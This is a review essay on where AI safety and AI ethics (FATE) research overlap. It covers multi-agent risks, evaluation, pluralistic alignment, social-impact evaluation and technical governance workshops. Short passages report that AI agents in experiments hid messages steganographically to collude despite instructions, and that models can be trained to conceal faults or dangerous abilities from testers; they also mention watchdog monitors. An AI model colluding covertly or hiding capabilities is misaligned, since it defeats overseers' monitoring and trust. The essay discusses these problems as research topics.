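One challenge in scientific understanding is that a group of AI agents can cause harm even if each agent is safe by itself. The basic reason comes from game theory. Suppose ten agents each manage a fishing boat for a different owner. An extra trip earns the owner 10 but depletes the stock, which costs all ten owners 2 each. The trip gains its owner 10 − 2 = 8, so every agent sends its boat. Each owner then earns 10 and loses 10 × 2 = 20, ending up 10 worse off, although every agent did what its owner wanted.

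Anwar and colleagues identify five safety problems that arise when language models interact with other agents. One is that developers train a model mostly on text and hardly at all on such interactions, so nobody knows how it will behave in a negotiation. The researchers suggest measuring traits such as selfishness, spite and the ability to keep a promise.

Many agents also run on the same few models, so they can fail together. If ten independent agents each have a 1% chance of mishandling a message, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 10²⁰, but it is 1 in 100 if they are copies that respond identically. Giving each agent a different personality might help, but it is an open question whether that would make them different enough.

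Groups of agents may also develop abilities that no member has, which testers who examine one agent at a time would miss. Agents may collude, for example by using steganography to hide messages in innocent-looking text. Anwar and colleagues describe experiments in which agents did this even when explicitly told not to. Rewording all messages between agents might destroy the hidden content, but perhaps not if the agents encode it in the meaning instead of the wording.

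The last problem is how much of the older research on cooperation applies to language-model agents. Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied contracts, reputations and punishments as ways to make agents cooperate, but their agents were small and had explicit goals. Language-model agents are very large, have no explicit goal, and share many human biases.

Nine questions follow, including whether developers could build "watchdog" agents that detect collusion. Some of the answers could also be useful to FATE researchers. For example, if every bank used the same model, they could all mistakenly reject the same applicant.

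### Tests that mislead

Among the development methods, evaluation is the challenge closest to FATE. Anwar and colleagues call the state of evaluation a crisis because several kinds of error can affect the same score, some raising it and others lowering it. With special prompting and a tool for running code, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.9% to 84.3%, so testing with an ordinary prompt would have badly underestimated its ability. Contamination can raise scores, since a model may have seen the test questions in its training text. On programming problems from before its training data ended, GPT-4 did better on popular ones than on obscure ones, but it showed no such advantage on newer problems.

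Developers also train models to pass well-known tests. ChatGPT seemed free of stereotypes in simple tests, but showed them strongly when researchers told it to play a character. A FATE researcher would call this hidden prejudice. Anwar and colleagues treat it mainly as a measurement problem and ask how testers can uncover a fault that a developer has trained a model to hide, a question that also applies to a model that conceals a dangerous ability.

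The judges of model answers are also unreliable. Language models used as graders give higher ratings to long answers and to their own. Human raters are biased too, and many crowdworkers now use language models to do the rating. Most testing is in English, so testers overlook failures in other languages. The agenda's examples come from the award-winning SoLaR paper and a study that found gender stereotypes in ChatGPT's translations into languages such as Bengali and Turkish.

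The seventh problem will matter more as models improve, because people cannot easily judge work that is better than their own. Proposed solutions include having two models debate in front of a human judge and splitting a hard task into parts that a person can check. Anwar and colleagues doubt that most real tasks can be split so neatly. They finish with 13 questions, including whether researchers can describe human preferences better than the Bradley–Terry model does.

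### The five sociotechnical challenges

Anwar and colleagues argue that the sociotechnical problems would remain even if researchers solved all the technical ones. They ask for methods that technical safety research seldom uses, such as qualitative work and studies led by affected communities. They also ask evaluators to consider how their own position in society affects their judgement. For each challenge they list the fields that should help. For trust, they list social workers and journalists as well as experts on how people use computers.

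**Values (13 questions).** Developers commonly aim for a model that is helpful, harmless and honest. Anwar and colleagues found little work that justifies this choice over alternatives such as human rights. They also note that people can express their values in many ways, for example by choosing between two answers, stating a preference or agreeing on a principle. Developers mostly rely on the first, and Anwar and colleagues suspect this is largely for convenience.

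Sara Hooker, who moderated SoLaR's 2023 panel, coined the term "hardware lottery" for research ideas that succeed because they suit existing computers. The agenda extends the idea to values. Honesty is expensive to measure, so in practice developers concentrate on helpfulness and harmlessness. There may also be a profitability lottery, in which the methods that earn money soonest spread fastest.

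Anwar and colleagues worry that a small, privileged group of developers will impose its values on everyone, and that some will hold consultations only for show. They also question the goal of "value alignment", because somebody could use a well-behaved model to gain power over other people. One useful experiment would train two copies of the same model on the values of the same people, one using their choices between answers and the other using principles they wrote. After several months of use, the researchers would ask those people which version they endorse.

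The 14 questions on misuse cover disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, weapons, and misuse in fields such as health and education. Anwar and colleagues complain that there are many general warnings and few rigorous studies. They suggest observing white-hat hackers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, to learn how much a language model helps them. Such a study might compare how many employees fall for a fraudulent email written with and without a model's help. Language models are also good at moderating content, which is useful for safety, but a government could use them for censorship.

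Anwar and colleagues pose seven questions about trust. They define trustworthiness as assurance that users will not suffer accidental harm, and their concerns include stereotypes, uneven performance, overreliance and leaks of private information. They ask whether users get better at judging a model's reliability as they gain experience. An experiment could test this by having people bet small sums on whether each answer is right and comparing their accuracy in the first and tenth weeks.

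The definition covers only users, so it leaves out the rejected applicants whom much of FATE research began by studying. The questions also cover how models portray groups of people, whether or not those people are users.

The agenda has 14 questions about economic effects, covering jobs, inequality, education and poorer countries. One is how developers can design systems that help workers instead of replacing them. Another is whether automation could weaken skilled workers' ability to resist immoral uses of technology. Krueger and five others developed a broader version of this concern a year later in *Gradual Disempowerment*. To forecast the effect on jobs, economists could publish predictions for particular occupations and check them against employment figures two years later.

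**Governance (35 questions).** This is by far the longest list. Anwar and colleagues ask whether governments should slow AI progress, who is accountable when a model causes harm, and whether regulators could govern AI by controlling access to computing power. They also ask how much influence companies have over academia and policy. Some of the answers would be technical, such as a way for a regulator to check, without seeing a company's secrets, its claim that it trained a model only on licensed text.

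### Does it work as a joint agenda?

The agenda contains more of FATE's subjects than its title suggests, but treats them unevenly.

| FATE concern | Where it appears | How Anwar and colleagues treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and neglect of particular groups | Trust | Three questions |
| Effects on poorer countries | Economic effects | Three questions |
| Corporate power | Governance | Three questions |
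| A say for marginalized groups | Governance | One question |
| Rights of people who label data | Governance | One question, shared with the rights of writers |
| Whose values a model follows | Values | Most of a challenge, as a problem of alignment |
| Weaker safeguards in some languages | Evaluation, backdoors | An example of a blind spot and a possible route for attackers |
| Automated hiring | Values | An example of how to test a model's values |
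| Definitions of fairness, appeals against automated decisions | None | No question |

The agenda includes separate questions on power, labour and global inequality, which a FATE researcher could work on without accepting any premise about advanced AI. But it often presents prejudice and exclusion as evidence of another problem, such as a faulty test or a security gap. This framing can still be useful, because a company that ignores complaints about unfairness may respond to a security hole, though its security team may lose interest in the people who reported the hole after closing it.

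The agenda's omissions are topics that FATE researchers studied before language models. The 213 questions on the website don't cover which definitions of fairness still work when the data are prejudiced, which Liao and Naghizadeh studied, or recourse for people whom a program turns down. SoLaR's calls, by contrast, cited work on court risk scores. The agenda's focus on language models partly explains the gap, though companies already use these models to sort job applicants.

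Krueger told readers of the Alignment Forum that the agenda does not focus on existential safety, although he saw a growing overlap between that subject and mainstream work on language models. He and Anwar also warned them against treating safety as a purely technical problem, quoting their paper's description of "an excessively narrow technical focus" as a critical challenge in itself. The warning was useful on that forum, though few FATE researchers would have needed it.

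The agenda's balance of authors is a weakness. Many of the people who wrote the sociotechnical questions work on safety, and the two closest to FATE only advised. If fairness researchers had helped to lead the work, the list would probably have had more than three questions on how models portray people.

### An objection to "safety-performance trade-offs"

One reader of the forum post praised the agenda but objected to the term "safety-performance trade-off". Anwar and colleagues use it for cases in which making a model safer makes it less useful, as when training a chatbot against harmful answers makes it less helpful. They chose it over the more common "alignment tax" partly because "tax" suggests that a developer who pays it will get an aligned system. The reader thought the new term shared one of the old term's main faults, apparently this suggestion.

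The reader proposed speaking of a trade-off between performance and a lower bound on risk. Write p for a system's performance and m(p) for the lowest risk that any developer could achieve at that level. A real system's risk r then satisfies

r ≥ m(p)

A developer who accepts a lower p may reduce m(p), but r can stay the same. A company could release a weaker model, test it carelessly, and still cause a disaster. The reader saw little danger in using the term for work on current models, but feared that people in governance would adopt it without the caveats. A regulator might then think that limiting performance is enough.

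The writer of the reply, apparently Krueger, said he had introduced the term in slides that gave a paperweight as an example of an AI system that maximizes safety. He still found the term acceptable but hoped for a better one. The paperweight shows that a system with no performance carries almost no risk, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the dispute is about useful systems that are somewhat restricted. In the agenda, Anwar and colleagues leave open how severe the trade-off is, citing evidence that Anthropic's Constitutional AI improved both helpfulness and harmlessness.

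### Where two of the questions stand

In 2024 Anwar and colleagues thought existing methods of machine unlearning, which aims to precisely remove knowledge and abilities from a model, were promising but unreliable. They wanted a method to work in situations unlike those it was designed for, work better than simply instructing the model, and leave unrelated skills intact. They also wanted the removal to survive further training and jailbreaks.

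Work from 2025 shows progress on only part of this. *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning* reports gains in fairness and reasoning, which are evidence of precision but don't prove that the knowledge is gone. The team that tested unlearning methods for SoLaR that year could recover deleted knowledge in at least one case, so developers cannot assume that a model has lost knowledge just because its output no longer includes it.

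Exact deletion, as in SISA, works only if the developer knows which data to remove. Nobody could list every document that helped a model learn enough chemistry to assist a poisoner, and many of those documents also taught it things that a pharmacist needs. Whether unlearning could remove an ability was still an open question.

In the agenda, Anwar and colleagues ask whether there is a better model of human preferences than Bradley–Terry. They list the question under errors by human raters, as if the main problem were noise. In a narrow sense it had already been answered, because Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a distribution of scores at the first SoLaR that better describes what people want.

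*The Alignment Game* (2025) gives developers another reason to replace the formula. Its impossibility proof applies to processes based on Bradley–Terry, so a different formula might avoid it. But no formula can decide how much weight a mocked minority should have against an amused majority. The technical question has become one about how to choose a model's values in a fair and just way, which Anwar and colleagues listed under values.

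## Workshops built around one shared problem: evaluation, plural values and governance

SoLaR's organizers offered authors thirteen topics, hoping to bring fairness and safety researchers together. Other organizers chose a single problem and invited anyone who could help with it. Two of their workshops met at NeurIPS in Vancouver in December 2024, as did the second SoLaR. One was about measuring AI's effects on society. The other was about how a model should treat people whose values conflict, a subject on which Anwar and colleagues had also listed open questions. A third workshop, on the technical tools that governments need to regulate AI, met at ICML in Vancouver in July 2025. Some of each workshop's organizers had already co-written a paper that divided its problem into parts.

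### Measuring what AI does to society

Companies usually publish a new language model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but no comparable standard exists for a model's effects on people. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) tried to lay the groundwork for one in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They gathered thirty experts from companies, universities, civil society and government for two workshops. At the first, the experts listed the effects that systems producing text, images, sound or video might have. At the second, they asked which of these effects could be measured. Thirty more researchers joined at a FAccT session in 2023, and contributors spent a year reviewing the existing tests.

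Solaiman and colleagues distinguish what a tester can learn from a "base system", one not yet applied to a particular use, from what appears only once people use it. They sort tests of base systems into seven categories.

| Category | What a tester might measure | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Whether a model links a group with insulting traits | Tests can also flag harmless facts, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance |
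| Cultural values and sensitive content | How a model's answers compare with surveys of people's values | Most studies treat a country as a single culture |
| Disparate performance | Accuracy for each language, dialect or group | There are too many subgroups to test, and small ones have little data |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | Equipment makers and data centres disclose too little |
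| Privacy and data protection | Whether a model repeats personal details from its training text | Testers often cannot see that text |
| Financial costs | The price of training a model and of using it | Human labour and other costs stay hidden |
| Data and content moderation labour | Workers' pay and conditions, compared with published standards | Companies outsource the work and document little of it |

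The categories overlap in practice. Companies often charge by the token, and a model splits text in a language it has rarely seen into more tokens. If a question takes 10 tokens in English and 30 in another language, people who ask it in that language pay three times as much, probably for a worse answer. Yong, Menghini and Bach had shown that safeguards are also weaker in such languages. A developer who tested only average accuracy would miss these problems.

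Five more categories cover people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Testing the model alone is rarely enough to evaluate these effects. To find out whether people trust what chatbots tell them, for example, researchers would have to survey users in several countries more than once. Solaiman and colleagues admit that few case studies support this half of the framework.

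Solaiman and colleagues' framework gives little attention to safety researchers' concerns. Under concentration of authority, they mention the few tests of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a chemical or biological weapon. They limited the framework to impacts that researchers had already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods, which leaves out a future system that escapes human control. They recommend treating all the categories as equally important. This protects subjects that companies might otherwise skip, such as data workers' pay, but it does not help a small developer who can afford only two tests choose which to run.

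Ten of the framework's 31 authors were among the twelve organizers listed for NeurIPS's *Evaluating Evaluations* workshop, held on 15 December 2024, the day after SoLaR. On their own site, EvalEval's *Evaluating Evaluations* (2024), the organizers said they wanted to involve everyone with a stake in a system, not only experts in machine learning. EvalEval's *Call for Tiny Papers* (2024) suited that aim by accepting two-page submissions, either a small piece of research or a "provocation" that challenged conventional wisdom. The suggested themes largely repeated the framework's categories and did not include alignment or dangerous capabilities.

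In line with the call, most of the 29 papers EvalEval lists as accepted are about bias, culture, labour or the quality of tests, and several of their authors are prominent in FATE, including Solon Barocas and Su Lin Blodgett. At least four titles bear on safety research. Jacob Haimes, who had a poster at SoLaR the day before, co-wrote a critique of a set of cybersecurity tests. Leif Hancox-Li and Borhane Blili-Hamelin asked whether ETHICS, a test of moral judgement that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published, is about ethics at all. The governance researcher Markus Anderljung wrote a paper with Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, Saffron Huang of Collective Constitutional AI, and Lujain Ibrahim.

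The organizers also set aside an unusual amount of time for conversation. *Evaluating Evaluations*, the day's slides by Ghosh, Talat and colleagues, lists four rounds of small-group discussion totalling 90 minutes. The questions included whether developers or outsiders should run evaluations and whether researchers can work on cultures other than their own. The organizers, whose own taxonomy had seven categories and twelve subcategories, also asked how to avoid "death by a thousand taxonomies".

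The most useful talk for both communities came from a group at Microsoft Research and several universities. In the longer version, *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that testing generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long faced. They distinguish four levels: the many things people mean by a phrase such as "demeaning language", an explicit definition, an instrument (perhaps a set of prompts and instructions for raters), and the resulting scores. Researchers have to settle on the definition before they build the instrument. Two companies may report different scores because their models differ, their definitions differ, or both. Lawyers or members of an insulted group can argue about a definition without knowing how to program.

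The same argument applies to a safety test for "deception". A tester has to decide whether a model deceives when it repeats a falsehood from its training text, or whether deception requires some sign that the model represents the truth internally. Dorner and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with personality tests for chatbots.

### From a workshop to a coalition

The workshop led to a lasting organization, the EvalEval coalition, which is hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI and has working groups on research, infrastructure and organization. The coalition reports that the original framework is now a chapter of an Oxford University Press handbook on generative AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2025) is the coalition's study of which effects developers test for and which ones outsiders do. Its advisers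 included Solaiman and Stella Biderman, who had been on SoLaR's 2023 panel.

The EvalEval coalition has also moved closer to safety research. In *Evaluating AI in Practice* (2025), it announced a workshop in San Diego on 8 December 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to the page, the workshop had 121 attendees.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) explains that evaluators of all kinds store results in incompatible formats, and that different software can give different scores for nominally the same test. If one laboratory reports 71% for a model and another reports 64%, nobody can tell without a record of the prompts and settings whether the second laboratory tested something harder. The coalition's tool provides a shared format and a public collection to which anyone can add results. EvalEval uses that collection in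 its "evaluation cards", which present a model's results together.

The workshop's scope had widened by the time it was held at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in San Diego on 4 July. MCML's *ACL 2026 Workshop on Evaluating Evaluations* (2026) describes a half-day on the practical challenges of testing generative AI, with a panel on how developers use evaluations and a shared task to build a standard database of results. The description does not mention social impact. The wider scope gives safety testers a reason to attend, but bias and data workers' pay may get less attention among dozens of subjects.

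A more basic objection is that no set of tests can predict how a system will affect society. Any list of impacts rests on an assumption about what causes harm, often that the cause is a flaw in the model. But a chatbot could pass every test of bias and still harm job applicants because an employer uses it to reject people without giving reasons. On this view, regulators should put less effort into prediction and more into oversight after release, as Ezell and Loeb had proposed at SoLaR. Solaiman and colleagues partly agree, writing that evaluations cannot justify uses that violate people's rights. Testing still helps regulators, who need evidence to hold anyone responsible.

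### Three kinds of pluralism

A tester who finds that a model favours one group's values still has to say what the model should do instead. Ordinary preference training treats disagreement between raters as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three ways for a single model to represent people who disagree. Two of its twelve authors, Yejin Choi and Liwei Jiang, helped organize SoLaR that year.

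Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a town should ban cars from its centre. Of every 100 residents, 55 want a full ban, 35 want exemptions for deliveries and disabled drivers, and 10 want no ban.

A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. For a question x, the window is the set

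W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

and the model's response has to cover all of it. The chatbot would explain the three positions and leave out a proposal to slash drivers' tyres. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people agree with it. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold. If the threshold is 5%, the window contains all three positions. If it is 15%, the residents who oppose any ban disappear from the answer. A threshold that is too low creates the opposite problem, because the chatbot may give a baseless view the same standing as a well-supported one.

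A model with steerable pluralism adopts a perspective on request. Given the question and an attribute such as "shopkeeper", it should produce an answthat reflects that attribute. The shopkeepers' association could then use it to draft a letter to the council. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels can lead to stereotypes. The model may write as if every shopkeeper opposes the ban, though some would welcome more pedestrians.

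Distributional pluralism means that the model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of some population G:

P(the model answers y to x) = P(a member of G answers y to x)

If the chatbot were asked 100 times, it would support a full ban about 55 times. This would help a researcher testing a survey on a model before paying real respondents. But a resident who asked once for advice would get an answer picked at random, and the model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

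One model may be unable to do all of this at once. If the chatbot explains all three positions every time, its answers cannot vary as individual residents' answers do. Sorensen and colleagues therefore recommend different kinds of pluralism for different uses, and say that a customer-support system may not need this random variation.

### Does alignment training narrow a model's answers?

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that ordinary alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. They compared language models before and after such training with people's answers to multiple-choice questions, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the distribution of the model's, and M is the average of the two, one common form of the distance is

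d(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P(y) log₂[P(y)/M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂[Q(y)/M(y)])

where the sums run over the possible answers. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If the chatbot supported a full ban 95 times out of 100, exemptions 5 times and no ban never, its distance from the residents would be about 0.42.

The tests covered versions of LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3. The distance between the answers of Google's Gemma and those of Americans on an international opinion survey rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it. Across all the models, the distance rose in 23 of 24 such comparisons, including all 18 that used opinion surveys. The other six used a personality questionnaire, which Dorner and colleagues' results make hard to interpret. The results for GPT-3 are weaker evidence, because OpenAI had replaced the original models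 and the researchers could not confirm how it had trained the new ones.

The finding also concerns only one kind of pluralism. An aligned chatbot may pick the same multiple-choice option every time and still describe several views when allowed to write a paragraph. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that Overton pluralism is compatible with ordinary alignment training because longer answers typically include a few perspectives.

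Sorensen and colleagues also proposed tests that score a model against a "jury" of people whose judgements stay separate until a stated formula combines them. One family of formulas, for jurors' ratings j₁ to jₙ, is

w = [(j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α expresses how much the developer dislikes inequality. The formula is the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1. Suppose three jurors rate one answer 10, 10 and 4 and another 7, 7 and 7. The first answer wins by 8 to 7 at α = 0, but loses by about 6.7 to 7 at α = 2. As α grows without limit, an answer's score approaches its lowest rating. Standard training also involves a choice of this kind, but it is hidden in the way people's ratings are combined. A developer who has to publish α can expect people to debate the choice.

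### The Pluralistic Alignment workshop

NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* lists nine organizers, including Mitchell Gordon, a co-author of the roadmap, and Maarten Sap. The workshop met on 14 December 2024, the same day as AFME and SoLaR. Sap was also an organizer of SoLaR.

According to MINT Lab's *NeurIPS Keynote*, Seth Lazar, who had organized the Stanford workshop, gave a keynote on the philosophical foundations of pluralistic alignment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell, who was on SoLaR's AGI panel) gave another.

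The machine-learning contributions included Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *PAL*, which was on SoLaR's programme as well. PAL replaces the single score that the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer with an "ideal point" model. It treats people and answers as points in the same space and assumes that a person prefers whichever answer is closer. If u is the person's position, then the person prefers a to b when

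‖a − u‖ < ‖b − u‖

Two people in different places can rank the same answers in opposite orders, and neither ranking counts as an error. PAL can learn that a joke appeals to six annotators and offends the other four, but developers still have to decide what to show someone whose view they don't know.

In *Pluralistic Alignment over Time*, Klassen and colleagues (2024) drew on fairness research to suggest judging a system over a series of decisions, so that it could reflect different people's values at different times. If six people in an office like jazz and four like rock, a system that follows the majority will play jazz every day, while one that takes turns could play rock on four days out of ten. Taking turns doesn't work for a decision that can be made only once, such as whether to demolish a neighbourhood for a road.

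The sharpest criticism came from within the workshop, where Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warned of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a developer uses trivial variety to disguise a model that serves one set of values. For example, a company might let users choose between a formal and a friendly chatbot that give the same answers about politics. Kasirzadeh also argued that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism, and that treating it as a universal good contradicts pluralism itself. She proposed "value cards" to record what kind of pluralism a system has.

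Sorensen and colleagues had already conceded that different uses call for different kinds of pluralism, so they could accept much of this. The harder objection concerns people who reject pluralism, such as those who believe that one religious law binds everyone. A chatbot that lists this belief as one of several reasonable views contradicts it. Developers cannot avoid taking a side on this, but they can disclose that they have, which is roughly what a value card would require.

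Researchers took up the three definitions quickly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that combined a base model with several models of particular communities and needed a further model to summarize their answers. Its own method trains one small model to give the range of views directly. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that make decisions for organizations, found a limit to such work. In one domain, models were about equally accurate in their output even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organization's way of deciding. For example, two models might approve the same loans although one weighs income, as the bank's policy requires, and the other relies on the applicant's address. Testers who looked only at the decisions would not see the difference.

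The workshop returned on 11 July 2026, in Seoul, as ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*. Four of the original organizers remained, and Taylor Sorensen and Jiang joined them. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026) arranged its call by discipline, with separate questions for philosophers, machine-learning researchers, specialists in human-computer interaction, social scientists and policy researchers. One question for social scientists was how to deal with a pluralistic model that represents values some cultures find offensive. The organizers hoped to include AI safety experts and listed Kasirzadeh as a speaker. They asked for papers of four to eight pages and, because of the number of submissions, required each to have an author willing to review.

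### Technical tools for governing AI

Even if a society agrees on what it wants from AI, its government may be unable to check whether companies comply. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) gave the name "technical AI governance" to technical work that helps people make and enforce decisions about AI. They distinguish it from safety research because it doesn't directly aim to make a system safer. Unlike sociotechnical research, it treats technical work as a means of governing.

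Reuel and colleagues arrange the open problems in a grid. The columns are "targets", the parts of an AI system that a government might want to influence, and the rows are "capacities", things people need to be able to do. This is a shortened version.

| Capacity | Data | Computing power | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find problematic material in training data | Identify the chips that matter for AI | Test models reliably | Measure effects after release |
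| Access | Let outsiders study data without exposing private details | Provide computing power for research | Let outsiders examine models | Share records of use |
| Verification | Check which data a developer used | Check where chips are | Check developers' claims about a model | Check audits and recognize AI-made content |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Build chips that resist tampering | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks and resist harmful modification |

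Two more capacities apply to every column. Operationalization means turning legal goals into technical requirements, and ecosystem monitoring means tracking how the industry and its effects change.

A rule about training shows how the parts of the grid depend on each other. Suppose developers must report any training run above a certain amount of computing power. A company could avoid reporting by splitting a run between three cloud providers, each of which would see an amount below the limit. To enforce the rule, the government needs a way to recognize related computing jobs without giving providers access to their customers' secrets. It also has to decide which hardware counts. American export controls of October 2022 allowed Nvidia to sell a compliant chip, the A800, that could still handle complex AI work. The chip sold well in China until the United States tightened the rules a year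 later.

The grid also covers problems close to FATE. One arises when maintainers find that a public data set of web addresses includes links to abusive images. If they delete those addresses, anyone can find the images by comparing the old and new lists. Reuel and colleagues ask how to remove such data quietly, but note that secret edits could also hide a developer's misconduct. Another problem is how to measure bias that comes from the overall mixture of a data set rather than from any single item.

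Reuel and colleagues' agenda has 33 authors from a wide range of organizations. Four of them, Solaiman, Sara Hooker, Sasha Luccioni and Jessica Newman, had also worked on the social-impact framework. The others include Yoshua Bengio, Anderljung and the SoLaR organizer Alan Chan. According to a note in the paper, only Reuel and Bucknall necessarily endorse everything in it, so the author list is better evidence of broad consultation than of agreement.

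### Who came to the governance workshops

Reuel and Bucknall were two of the eight listed organizers of ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance*, which met on 19 July 2025. Lisa Soder, another co-author of the agenda, worked at interface, a European policy institute. Its announcement of the event, *Technical infrastructure for AI oversight*, said that regulators and companies often lack the tools to carry out policies that exist on paper. The organizers wanted researchers to meet people from governance institutions.

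Ududec, an invited speaker from the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Beyond Pass/Fail* how the institute reads transcripts of AI agents' tests as well as counting successes. An agent may fail a hacking test because the test computer was broken, and the pass rate alone would then make the agent look less dangerous than it is.

ICML's programme lists authors but not paper titles, so it is clearer who took part than what they said. One team of 34 included people from nearly every part of this history. Among them were Avijit Ghosh and Yacine Jernite, organizers of Evaluating Evaluations; the ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury; Anderljung; Nicholas Carlini, who helped organize the 2022 safety workshop; and Alondra Nelson, a discussant at Stanford. Other teams were much more specialized. Several worked on hardware or computing power and had no obvious FATE researcher.

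The organizers added "Research" to the name for the 2026 edition, in Seoul. In ICML's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Kevin Wei said the field still lacked a consistent venue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had six papers there. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one is about how governments might lose the option to govern AI if they wait, another is about how training spread over many locations could defeat controls on computing power, and a third is about restricting AI research. Few FATE researchers would have chosen these subjects, although they too want governments to be able to say no to companies.

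Reuel and colleagues anticipated two criticisms. The first is techno-solutionism, the habit of applying technical fixes to problems that are partly moral or political. They accept that many governance problems need other remedies, such as giving affected countries a place in international decisions. The second is that the tools could be misused. A chip that reports what it is computing could expose a secret training run, but a government could also use it to spy on people with ordinary reasons for owning powerful hardware. They do not claim that all the tools are feasible or take a position on which ones governments should use.

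A FATE critic could also object that the grid lists things to inspect and ways to inspect them, but has no column for the people a system affects. A regulator could verify where every chip is and still not know whether a benefits office uses AI to turn away eligible claimants. The entry on effects after release comes closest to covering this, but it is only one of sixteen.

### How much each problem needed both communities

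Of the three problems, plural values most needed different kinds of knowledge. Alignment researchers can train a model to present a range of views, but their methods don't determine which views to include. Philosophers and social scientists can argue about that, but it took experiments to show that ordinary training makes a model's answers less like a population's. Collective Constitutional AI and STELA had already encountered the same need in practice. However, the safety researchers needed were those who study how chatbots learn preferences. Deciding how a chatbot should discuss cars in a town centre doesn't require a view on superintelligence, so the subject may bring together people whose work was already fairly close.

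FATE researchers could have covered most of the original social-impact categories without help from AI safety, and the accepted papers suggest that they largely did. They needed safety researchers more once the subject became the quality of tests in general. An institute that tests for deception or hacking skills has the same trouble defining what it is looking for as a researcher who tests for stereotypes, and it can contribute experience of testing agents that act over many steps. The joint event of December 2025 is therefore better evidence of a shared problem than the 2024 workshop.

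Technical governance needs the widest range of expertise, but the work can be divided up. An engineer can work on tamper-resistant chips without meeting anyone who studies how data workers live, though both can call their work part of the field. The field is therefore a useful meeting place but a weak example of what some researchers call a bridging problem, one that neither side can solve alone. Both sides are needed more when two parts of the grid conflict. For example, wider access helps outside auditors but can also make a dangerous model easier to steal. To decide how much access to allow, a regulator would have to ask auditors what they would miss if they could only send the model questions, and ask security specialists how likely a theft is and what a thief could do. Reuel and colleagues describe this conflict but leave the balance for others to decide.

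## How far the two communities worked together

Two recent studies measured how separate the two communities are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what ethics and safety researchers write about. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examined which researchers write papers together. Both studies cover whole fields over several years, so a workshop with 60 papers could have had little effect on their results.

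### Subjects in common

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, with a cutoff of 9 July 2025. The ethics papers come from the FAccT and AIES proceedings since 2018, excluding proposals for talks and workshops. The safety sources include the NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety for 2022 to 2024 but not SoLaR, so only the safety set could include workshop papers.

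The two researchers worked from titles and abstracts. They first used software that groups texts with similar wording, then listed the risks and remedies that each field studies, including 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then labelled every paper, in random order, with up to three categories, using only the lists for the paper's own field in one round and the lists for both fields in the other. They treated an ethics paper that fitted a safety category, or the reverse, as a sign of overlap.

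The risks that both AI ethics and AI safety researchers study include systems that nobody can interpret, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque training data, data that change after training, and malicious use. Their reasons for studying these risks often differ. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations of a system so that people can hold someone accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers ask where training data came from because they are concerned about copyright and abusive material, whereas safety researchers ask what the data enable a model to do or memorize.

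Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh thought the most striking overlap among the remedies was in methods for learning human values and preferences. The Pluralistic Alignment workshop dealt with the same subject.

Other subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers gave much attention to algorithmic management at work, the unequal effects of climate damage, and the lack of recourse for people turned down by a program. Only safety researchers wrote much about self-improving agents, collusion between agents, or models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. Safety researchers almost never used participatory methods, in which the people affected help with the research.

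To see whether the fields were converging, the researchers used a program that turns each abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For an ethics paper e and a safety paper s, the similarity is

sim(e, s) = (e · s) / (‖e‖ ‖s‖)

The cosine similarity of two papers is the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that represent them, and it is 1 when the lists point the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh averaged it over every pair of papers from the same year and found that it rose over time. They also compared each field's papers with the average of the other field's whole collection. Safety papers had moved towards the ethics average more than ethics papers had moved towards the safety average.

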